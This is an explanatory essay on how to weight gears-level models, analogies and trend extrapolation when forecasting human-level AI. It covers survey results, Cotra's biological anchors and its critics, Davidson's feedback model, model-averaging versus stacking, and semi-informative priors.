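# How to weight gears-level models, analogies and trend extrapolation in forecasting human-level AI

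## The three methods and the question of weight

Human-level AI is AI that can do almost all of the economically relevant cognitive work that humans do. Forecasts of when it will arrive matter to governments, research funders and AI companies. Forecasters use three kinds of method. They can build a gears-level model of the causes and components that such a system needs, draw analogies with other developments and ask how often or how fast those succeeded, or extrapolate a measured trend until it reaches a level that seems to amount to human ability. This division comes from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, a group of researchers who published a map of the disagreements about advanced AI in 2021.

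The methods can disagree by decades. In January 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared the main forecasts. A causal model that estimates computing needs from the human brain had a median of 2052, while a model based on the success rates of comparable developments had a median beyond 2100. Recent trend extrapolations suggest much earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) noted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that AI agents could complete week-long tasks by the late 2020s if the longer-run trend held. That is a lower bar than human-level AI, but a forecaster who expects the remaining capabilities to follow quickly would infer human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. Someone deciding whether to fund a research programme that needs fifteen years to produce useful results, for example, has to decide how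 much to trust each of the three forecasts.

### What the date is a date of

Some of the disagreement arises because forecasters are answering different questions, not because they use different methods. Many use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but not all define it the same way. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project defines HLMI as machines that can perform, or quickly learn to perform, almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, sets a higher bar, with HLMI achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Transformative AI is instead defined by its effects on society. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term in 2016, meant AI that brings about a change at least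 as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution.

The wording of the question made a large difference to the forecasts in the survey by Grace and colleagues. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047. For "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could feasibly do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 50 percent date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all occupations, or nearly all. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than 60 years.

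Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the question about full automation of labor did not. Respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they reached the second question, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Or they may have pictured firms adopting the machines, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues misread the question this way when they describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment. If specialists can misread the question in a published report, respondents working through a long questionnaire probably did too.

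### Timelines

A single year is an incomplete summary of a forecast. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone arrives. Its median is the year by which the milestone has a 50 percent chance of having happened, and its tails are the probability on very early and very late dates. In the survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The resulting timeline for HLMI had a median of 2047 but reached 10 percent by 2027. The earlier date matters more than the median to someone worried about being unprepared.

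Even the form of the question changes the forecast. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of arriving, and their median was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two forms equally because nobody knew which was more accurate.

Late tails are easy to lose when a forecast comes with a condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, the milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.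 The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying through gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall median falls somewhere between those years and not in 2050. (The multiplication is only approximate, because each figure is a median over different people's answers.)

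### The methods in outline

A gears-level model derives the date of human-level AI from the parts and causes needed to build it. The word "gears" comes from the online forum LessWrong. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *gears level*, the variables of such a model constrain one another so tightly that it is hard to imagine changing one without changing others. A simple example uses compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running AI, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). If training a human-level system takes a thousand times more compute than the largest project can now afford, and the affordable amount grows tenfold every three years, the system becomes affordable in nine years. If the forecast fails, the forecaster can check whether the error was in the requirement, the growth rate, or the assumption that compute was the obstacle.

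An analogy-based method estimates when human-level AI will arrive from how often or how fast comparable past developments, called the reference class, succeeded. If ambitious scientific projects had succeeded about once in every fifty years of serious effort, a forecaster might start by giving human-level AI a 2 percent chance of arriving in any one year, without knowing anything about how AI works.

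Trend extrapolation continues a measured curve until it reaches a level taken to mean human-level AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025. At that rate, growing from five hours to a forty-hour working week would take three doublings, or about 21 months. The curve cannot show whether a forty-hour horizon on software tasks has much to do with human cognitive work as a whole.

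### The inside view and the outside view

Forecasters often sort these methods by a distinction that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky drew in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) between singular information, which is about the case at hand, and distributional information, which is about outcomes in similar cases. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of novels in general are distributional. People planning a project focus mostly on its own parts and underestimate how long it will take. A strike, a late delivery or unusual weather can delay a building. Each is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. Kahneman and Tversky called this underestimation the planning fallacy, and their remedy was to ask how long similar projects usually take.

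They spoke of an "internal" and an "external" approach, later called the inside view and the outside view. The inside view reasons from the details of the case, and the outside view reasons from the record of similar cases. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view. The standard illustration is a textbook that Kahneman's own team was writing for Israeli schools. In *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the "inside view"*, he recalls that after about a year's work everyone on the team wrote down how much longer a full draft would take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had made one of those guesses, how similar teams had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls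 the accuracy of that outside-view forecast a fluke and does not offer it as evidence for the method. His general claim is only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

The 1977 report implicitly describes a way to set a weight. The forecaster finds the average for the reference class, makes an intuitive estimate for the case, and settles somewhere between the two, closer to the class average the less predictable such outcomes are. But Kahneman and Tversky recognized that this method is limited, because some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record. One of their examples was predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. They added that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant distributional data. Forecasting the arrival of human-level AI is much more like the leukemia case than like forecasting the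 sales of a novel.

The three methods don't divide neatly into inside and outside views. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project puts gears-level models under the inside view and the other two methods under the outside view, but trends fit this scheme poorly. Kahneman's team had extrapolated from the time that its first two chapters took, and he counts that as the inside view. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo listed what people discussing AI call by each name. Bare trend extrapolation was on his outside-view list, but extrapolation with an argument for choosing that particular trend was on the inside-view list. Ajeya Cotra's well-known compute-based model of AI timelines was on both. Analogies also fit loosely, since an analogy may rest on two or three cases with weak similarities, whereas a proper reference class needs a larger sample and a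 closer match. Kokotajlo complains that the good reputation of reference classes gets extended to anything else called an outside view. Naming the method avoids this and makes clear what is being weighted.

### Two meanings of weight

A method's weight is the share of influence its result has on the combined forecast. Forecasters who agree on this definition may still mean different things by a weight of 60 percent.

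The statisticians Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, compare two ways of arriving at weights. Suppose that several models $M_1, \dots, M_K$ have each seen the same data $y$, and each gives a distribution for an unknown quantity $\Delta$, such as a date. Bayesian model averaging combines them as

$$p(\Delta \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\Delta \mid M_k, y)\, p(M_k \mid y).$$

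Here the weight $p(M_k \mid y)$ is the probability, given the data $y$, that model $k$ is the true one. It depends on how plausible the model was beforehand and how much probability it gave to the data. The weights add up to one because the procedure assumes that the true model is on the list.

Stacking drops that assumption. It leaves out one observation at a time, lets every model predict the missing observation from the rest, and looks for the mixture that would have predicted best. Write $q_{ki}$ for the probability that model $k$ gives to observation $i$ after seeing all the others. With $n$ observations, the stacking weights are the non-negative numbers $w_1, \dots, w_K$, adding up to one, that make this score as large as possible:

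$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(w_1 q_{1i} + w_2 q_{2i} + \dots + w_K q_{Ki}\right).$$

The weight $w_k$ is a coefficient that reduces error, and it doesn't imply that model $k$ is true. If one thermometer always reads two degrees high and another two degrees low, both are wrong, but the average of their readings is exact. Yao and colleagues recommend model averaging when the true model is among the candidates. When it isn't, averaging moves towards the single least bad model as data accumulate and loses what the others could have added.

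The two kinds of weight can differ sharply on the same models. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, had a language model write candidate statistical models of the losses that US counties suffer from natural hazards. For hurricanes, Bayesian averaging put practically all the weight on one candidate, while their version of stacking split almost all of it between two others, about 76 percent to 24. The two methods predicted losses about equally well in counties held back from the fitting. The experiment was small, with 20 counties to fit and 10 to test on, but it shows that a model can get nearly 100 percent of the weight without predicting better than its rivals.

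Suppose a forecaster gives a gears-level model a weight of 60 percent. If she means the probability that its assumptions are right, the other 40 percent has to cover every way they could be wrong, including the possibility that the analogies and trends are wrong too, which needs its own distribution. If she means a coefficient, she can reasonably give weight to a method she believes is false, provided its errors offset those of the others. The coefficient meaning suits AI timelines better, since nobody supposes that any of the three methods describes AI development exactly. But stacking learns its coefficients from outcomes, and human-level AI has not arrived and will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Coefficients therefore have to come from nearer milestones, the record of other technologies, or judgment.

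### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks model

The project that posed the question of weights covered more than timelines. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), its summary report, describes an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The team started with a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the key disagreements in those debates and expanded it into a software model. Each node in the model is a hypothesis or a quantity, each link is an influence of one on another, and users can enter their own probabilities. The model's final outputs are the likelihoods of various disasters. The date of HLMI is an intermediate step, because it determines how much time safety research has. As of 2021 the team had done little of the quantitative work, and the timeline part is more useful as an outline of what a forecast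 depends on than as a source of dates.

Two modules provide inputs to the timeline part of the model. The hardware module estimates the compute available to an HLMI project each year by dividing the project's likely budget by the cost of compute. The other module covers general beliefs about intelligence, such as whether small improvements are easy to make near the human level, or whether the human brain is essentially a scaled-up primate brain. The model uses these inputs to make three estimates. The gears-level estimate models several separate routes to HLMI, including present-day deep learning, simulated evolution and brain emulation, and takes the date of whichever succeeds first. The analogy estimate uses reference classes of earlier projects and upheavals. The extrapolation extends trends in automation and in the subfields of AI. The model then weights and combines the three estimates,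 and it can move the resulting date later for users who think HLMI would already be causing more disruption if it were close.

All three methods estimate a date, but only the gears-level estimate also indicates which kind of system will arrive first. Later parts of the model require this information because which safety measures would work depends on the kind of system. A user who puts most of the weight on analogies or trends gets a date without the kind of system, and the team asked readers to suggest ways to fix this.

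The paper doesn't take a position on how to weight the three methods. It notes that people disagree about the proper weight for each method and about many of the underlying factors, some of which, such as hardware progress and general beliefs about intelligence, appear in several places in the model. Compute influences all three estimates, so two of them can give the same date because they share an assumption about it.

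## How gears-level models produce a date

Most gears-level models of AI timelines treat compute as the main obstacle and date human-level AI to the year when the largest project can afford to train it. Let $C_{\text{req}}$ be the compute required, $C_{\text{now}}$ the compute available to that project now, and $g$ the yearly growth in available compute, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The wait in years is then

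$$T = \frac{\log_{10}(C_{\text{req}} / C_{\text{now}})}{g}.$$

The growth rate combines three trends. AI companies spend more each year, each dollar buys more computation, and algorithmic progress (improvement in methods) gives the same performance for less compute. Forecasters multiply compute by the gain from algorithmic progress and call the result effective compute. Suppose that spending grows 1.5-fold a year, computation per dollar 1.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency 1.3-fold. Effective compute then grows about 2.5-fold, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, a year. If a human-level system needs $10^{33}$ FLOP and the largest project can afford $10^{25}$, the gap is eight orders of magnitude and the wait is 20 years. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

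| Input changed | Wait in years |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Requirement ten times higher | 22 |
| Requirement a thousand times lower | 12 |
| Spending stops growing | 35 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year | 10 |

A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the predicted date by only two or three years, because the date depends on the logarithm of the requirement. But an error in a growth rate compounds every year, so misjudging the rate of algorithmic progress can halve or double the predicted wait.

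Nobody knows the compute requirement for a human-level system to within a few orders of magnitude, so forecasters use a probability distribution for it. The chance that such a system is affordable by a given year is the share of that distribution below the effective compute available that year.

### Biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, which forecasts transformative AI. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute it would need from several reference points in nature, which she called anchors.

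The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. The evolution anchor is the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed over the evolutionary history leading to humans. Nematode worms account for more than 90 percent of it. The other anchors start from a neural network's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In one, the network has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. In another, it has enough to match the computation of a human brain. According to Epoch AI, the estimates range from about $10^{24}$ FLOP, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to $10^{52}$, at the high end of the evolution anchor.

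For the network anchors, training compute also depends on the effective horizon length, which is how long the system has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay attacking the report, cites its figures as $10^{16}$ operations per second for a network equivalent to the brain and $10^{13}$ rounds of training. If each round takes one second to judge, training takes about $10^{29}$ FLOP. A horizon of a day, or nearly $10^5$ seconds, raises the total to about $10^{34}$, and a year raises it to about $3 \times 10^{36}$. Cotra therefore considered horizons from seconds to years. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks team questioned whether training compute grows in proportion to task length. A system that can write a 10-page book probably has most of the abilities needed for a 1,000-page one, and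 learning to write the longer book shouldn't take a hundred times as much training.

Cotra divided 90 percent of the weight among the anchors and, as Epoch AI notes, kept the other 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to find when each level of compute would become affordable. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

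### AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra's growth rates do not depend on what AI can do. But AI that automates part of AI research should speed up algorithmic progress and chip design before anyone builds a human-level system. Tom Davidson built this feedback into a model in 2023. He estimated the compute requirement as Cotra had, then divided research and development on AI software and hardware into many tasks. His central estimate was that automating all of them takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 20 percent of them.

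The simulation runs in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the share of tasks that AI can do from the current level of effective compute. It then adds AI's contribution to that of human researchers and converts the total into better algorithms and chips. In Davidson's starting settings, each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. The better algorithms and chips raise effective compute, so AI can do a larger share of tasks at the next step.

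AI assistance shortens the wait mostly near the end. Suppose that effective compute must grow by six more orders of magnitude, and that it grows by one order a year without AI assistance. The wait is then six years. If AI assistance raises growth to 1.5 orders a year after the first two orders, and to three a year after the first four, the three stages last 24, 16 and 8 months, or four years in total. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

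The feedback brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaces the brain comparison with a benchmark trend, gives 2040 as the result of Davidson's preferred settings. It reports that newer data move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

John Crox published one such update in 2025, changing the model's inputs in two steps. He first replaced the growth rates with measurements by Epoch AI, which suggested that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, against about 2.5-fold in the original settings. This moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He then judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. Since Davidson's model fixes the distance from that level to full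 automation, this judgment lowered the compute requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. Together, the two changes moved the date to late 2028. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5 percent is hard to ground empirically, and he thought anything from 1 to 10 percent possible. Someone who accepts the measurements but not this guess would get late 2034.

Epoch AI's GATE puts the same feedback into a model of the whole economy, in which investors decide how much output to put into AI. In some of its scenarios, more than a fifth of yearly output goes back into AI. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE gives AGI in 2034 with its median parameter values. This matches Crox's 2034, but the agreement is weak evidence. Epoch AI says GATE needs further work, including calibration against real-world data, before it gives realistic predictions, and the two models share a method for estimating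 the requirement.

### Several routes and several parts

Cotra and Davidson put a date on one route, the training of large neural networks. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project covers six named routes to HLMI:

- evolutionary algorithms
- deep learning with ordinary improvements
- hybrids of deep learning and symbolic reasoning
- designs based on cognitive science
- emulation or simulation of a brain
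- neuromorphic systems, which copy the brain's low-level workings without its overall structure

A seventh category covers methods nobody has proposed yet. Each named route needs enough hardware and the right software, and some need more. Brain emulation, for example, also requires scanning technology, neuroscience and public acceptance. Cotra's anchors provide estimates for several of the hardware requirements. The lifetime anchor, for instance, is used for the cognitive-science and neuromorphic routes, which try to imitate how people learn.

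The team could not model the causal parts of unknown methods, so it used the rate at which earlier methods had appeared. Researchers had come up with about six plausible methods in the 65 years since the field began in 1956, which suggests roughly a 9 percent chance of a new one each year. This part of the gears-level model is an estimate by analogy, so a user who trusts only the model's causal parts would have to leave it out.

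HLMI arrives in the model when the first route succeeds, and each route succeeds when its last requirement is in place. Both rules distort the date if the estimates contain errors. Suppose that two routes would both succeed in 2050, and that the forecaster's estimate for each is equally likely to be ten years too early or ten years too late, independently of the other. The earlier estimate is 2040 three times out of four and 2060 otherwise, so the average forecast is 2045, even though the estimate for each route is right on average. Now suppose that there is only one route, with two requirements that will both be in place in 2050, and that the estimates have the same errors as before. The later estimate is 2060 three times out of four, so the average forecast is 2055.

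When the two rules are combined, the direction of the bias depends on how finely the forecaster has divided the problem, which has nothing to do with AI. The average forecast is about 2051, slightly late, with two routes of two parts each, and about 2048, slightly early, with three such routes. The project's team recognized that the biases oppose each other, did not know which was larger, and corrected for neither.

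A model with many routes can be right to give an early date. If the routes' true dates are uncertain, having more routes makes an early success more likely, and only the part of the effect that comes from estimation errors is bias. The biases also shrink when the errors are shared, as when a wrong hardware forecast moves all the routes in the same direction. A model of brain emulation that Epoch AI reviewed dates emulation by the last of four requirements to be met, with a median of 2064. It treats the four as independent, although better brain scanners would probably speed up the neuroscience too.

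### Whether the brain constrains the date

Yudkowsky objects to more than the choice of numbers. He argues that the date depends on how much compute is available, how fast knowledge about building AI grows, and how much compute a human-level system needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The brain shows how much compute only one design needs, and evolution found that design by methods very unlike an engineer's. Averaging several estimates of the compute required doesn't help if none of them estimates the amount needed at a given level of knowledge.

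Yudkowsky applies the inference to energy to show that it proves too much. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to work, and he expects the same is true of computation. Holden Karnofsky, replying for Open Philanthropy, said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and had reached insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect. He thought that compute, unlike power, roughly met these conditions. His reply changes the argument by making the brain's relevance depend on an observed relationship between compute and ability.

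Yudkowsky also tested the report's treatment of algorithmic progress against the past. Cotra estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two or three years, or about a 50-fold gain between 2006 and 2021. If algorithmic progress works like a multiplier on compute, researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to reproduce any 2021 result with about 50 times the original compute. He considered this absurd, because in 2006 researchers could barely train deep networks and had no standard way to turn much more compute into much better results. The example shows that a single multiplier can describe steady refinement but not the arrival of a method that makes a task possible.

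His most quoted complaint is that the report's date fits Platt's law, a half-joking generalization by the writer Charles Platt that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. The report dates from 2020, and its median was near 2050. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts follow the law only loosely. People who used the report also reached different dates. Karnofsky's own median for transformative AI was 40 years away, and some people he knew had medians of 15 years or less. He added that if transformative AI does arrive around the middle of the century, "a few decades" will have been a good forecast for most of the time people were making it.

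Cotra had already considered new methods in the report. She argued that by the time the route she had costed becomes affordable, somebody will plausibly have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one, which makes the calculation a soft upper bound on the date. Karnofsky defended the report mainly as a bound on the date rather than a precise estimate. He also accepted that it gives no reason for someone who expects AI soon on other grounds to expect it later.

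Yudkowsky had already objected in the dialogue that an upper bound depends on the method it assumes actually working. He suspected that the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond its existing level, however much compute it received. Karnofsky thought that a similar design, refined over decades, would probably work. Models descended from GPT-3 have since gone far beyond it, which favours Karnofsky. But new training methods contributed to that progress, so it doesn't settle what the 2020 design could have done on its own.

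A date by which something will probably have happened is later than the best guess of when it will happen. So if the report's median of 2052 is read as a bound, averaging it with ordinary forecasts makes the combined date too late. Epoch AI averaged it this way in 2023, giving it half of the total weight among its model-based forecasts. Cotra expected the calculation to be too optimistic for the next few years, when data, testing or regulation could delay AI, and too pessimistic for the distant future, when somebody would probably have found another route. Overall, she treated it as a rough central estimate.

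### The input that made the date late

By February 2026 Alexander no longer considered a median in the 2050s plausible, and he went back to the report to find out what had gone wrong. That date is too late only relative to what he and the forecasters he follows now expect. Human-level AI has not arrived, and that spring the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still had a median of 2050 or later.

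Alexander, drawing on Crox's comparison with data from Epoch AI, found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the construction of giant data centers. They made a smaller error by ignoring the lengthening of training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they had put at 30 percent a year but which turned out to be 200 percent, a tripling each year.

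Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best model needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve directly on a benchmark but not on a system that nobody has built. She acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Later work found that the measured speed varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains, and progress at the frontier was faster.

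A rough recalculation shows how much the date depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap in the report at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it between 2020 and 2052 requires average growth of 0.375 orders of magnitude, or 2.4-fold, a year. That is slower than the 3.6-fold that Alexander quotes, presumably because spending can't outgrow the economy for three decades. Algorithmic progress of 30 percent a year accounts for 0.11 of the 0.375, which leaves 0.26 for hardware and spending. The second and third rows below keep that 0.26 fixed and change only the rate of algorithmic progress. The last row also raises the growth of physical compute to the recently measured 3.6-fold a year.

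| Growth assumed | Orders of magnitude per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1.3-fold a year, as in the report | 0.375 | 2052 |
| Algorithms 1.7-fold, the AlexNet result unadjusted | 0.49 | 2045 |
| Algorithms 3-fold | 0.74 | 2036 |
| Algorithms 3-fold and compute 3.6-fold | 1.03 | 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes 16 of the 20 years between the report's date and the last row. About seven of the 16 come from Cotra's decision to assume slower progress than the AlexNet figure implies, and the other nine from using AlexNet at all. Alexander is right that this input caused most of the error. His other evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. He says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox has put in Epoch AI's numbers, but changing the growth rates moved the date only to late 2034. Crox got from there to 2030 by lowering the requirement.

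One commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that the mistaken input was the real cause. The commenter suggested that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again, without meaning to deceive anyone. Alexander answered that she had little freedom, since AlexNet was the only suitable study and even rounding its result in the other direction would have left the date much too late. The table supports his second point, because the unadjusted figure still gives 2045. But the commenter pointed out that Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022 by changing about five other things, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She could therefore have moved the date by changing other inputs, whether or not social pressure influenced her choices.

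### One wrong input or a wrong method

Alexander concludes that the method held up well but a single estimate ruined the result. He argues that the strange anchors made little difference because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the answer.

A LessWrong user rejected this defence in a reply. Multiplying several rough guesses works when each is wrong by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel. With five such factors, the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But the method fails if one factor is unrelated to the quantity being estimated, and the user thought this was true of the computation of nematodes. If an economist gave a 10 percent chance to the end of the world and another 10 percent to unlimited wealth from visiting aliens, the balance between these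 extremes would be no reason to trust the remaining 80 percent. This is a good argument against trusting the width of Cotra's distribution. It is less convincing against the median, which comes mostly from the brain-sized networks, and the error that Alexander identified was elsewhere.

The reply also credited Yudkowsky with foreseeing that progress would come from sources the forecasting model left out. Since 2024, much of the improvement in AI has come from letting models compute for longer when they answer, while training compute has grown less than before. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. Alexander thinks the effect is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter on the reply estimated that longer computation gave developers about two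 years of progress almost free, but expected little more from it because long answers soon cost more than hiring people. If that is right, the omission hardly affects a forecast of 2052, but it matters much more to a forecaster using the same model today to decide between 2029 and 2032.

The retrospective evidence counts against Cotra's estimate more than against the method. Because the model kept its inputs separate, critics could find the faulty one, measure it and calculate how it changed the date, which they could not have done with an unexplained guess of 2052. Progress also came largely from compute, as the model required. But the corrected dates do not confirm the model, because they match current opinion rather than an observed outcome. The compute requirement, which Yudkowsky criticized most, remains untested.

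The model's stated uncertainty held up less well than its structure. Cotra gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency. Letting algorithmic progress range from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year would have produced central dates ranging from 2036 to 2052, even with no uncertainty about the anchors.

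The same caution now applies to spending on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026, Anthropic's had reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion and was growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's was growing threefold. Two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's to about $640 billion a year. Few companies could raise that much unless AI were already earning enormous revenues, so a model that extends the current growth rate could overestimate spending, the opposite of Cotra's error.

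## How analogies produce a date

A forecaster who uses analogies has to decide how much past failures should lower her expectations, but she doesn't need to know how much compute a human-level system requires. The resulting dates tend to be late. Epoch AI's 2023 comparison included two models of this kind, and both gave transformative or general AI only about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2100.

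### The rule of succession

The simplest calculation uses a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the sunrise. Suppose we know only that the sun has risen on each of the past $N$ days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that, before any observations, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After $N$ successes in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is $(N+1)/(N+2)$. Likewise, after $N$ failures in a row, it is $1/(N+2)$.

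*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) applies the rule to AGI, which it defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, so by the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without AGI. The rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20 percent for the 16 years through 2036.

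Davidson did this calculation mainly to show what is wrong with the rule. Before the first trial, the rule puts the chance of success at 50 percent. Someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99 percent, although nothing about AI had changed. Because the rule starts out so optimistic, its forecast is still too optimistic after 64 failed trials.

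### Semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failure but replaces the opening 50 percent with an estimate based on history. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one update a year, covering the effort and compute that went into AI and whether AGI exists yet. To turn those updates into a forecast, this person must choose a start date, decide what counts as a trial, and estimate the chance that the first trial succeeds. The last choice, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With a first-trial probability of $1/N$ and $v$ virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after $n$ failures is

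$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $N = 2$ and $v = 1$. Davidson chose $v$ by asking how strongly it is sensible to react to failure. Someone who starts with a probability of 1 in 100 and sees 50 failures moves to 1 in 150 if $v$ is 1, 1 in 600 if $v$ is 0.1, and 1 in 105 if $v$ is 10. He thought the reaction was too strong at 0.1 and too weak at 10, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

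The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimated it from several reference classes. He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded. After allowing for this selection bias, he made a conservative estimate of 1 in 300 a year and an optimistic one of 1 in 50. Technologies that transformed work and society gave an upper limit of 1 in 130. Mathematicians had resolved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, and this reference class had the best data but resembled AGI least. Davidson settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all the arguments behind these numbers fairly weak.

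The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 when each calendar year is a trial and $v$ is 1. The year 2000 is an alternative start date because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable around then.

| First-trial probability | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The start date hardly matters in the lower rows, because someone who expected a very long wait learns little from 64 failures. Her estimate for the next year falls only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,064. So a forecaster who puts AGI by 2036 at 1 percent must have believed before anyone tried that AGI would probably take many centuries, because decades of failure can't justify so low a figure on their own.

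Davidson also defined trials by research effort and by compute. A trial could be a 1 percent increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done. Since AI research was growing faster than research in general, this definition gives more trials per year and raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent. Counting each 1 percent increase in the compute of the largest training run as a trial raises the estimate to 15 percent.

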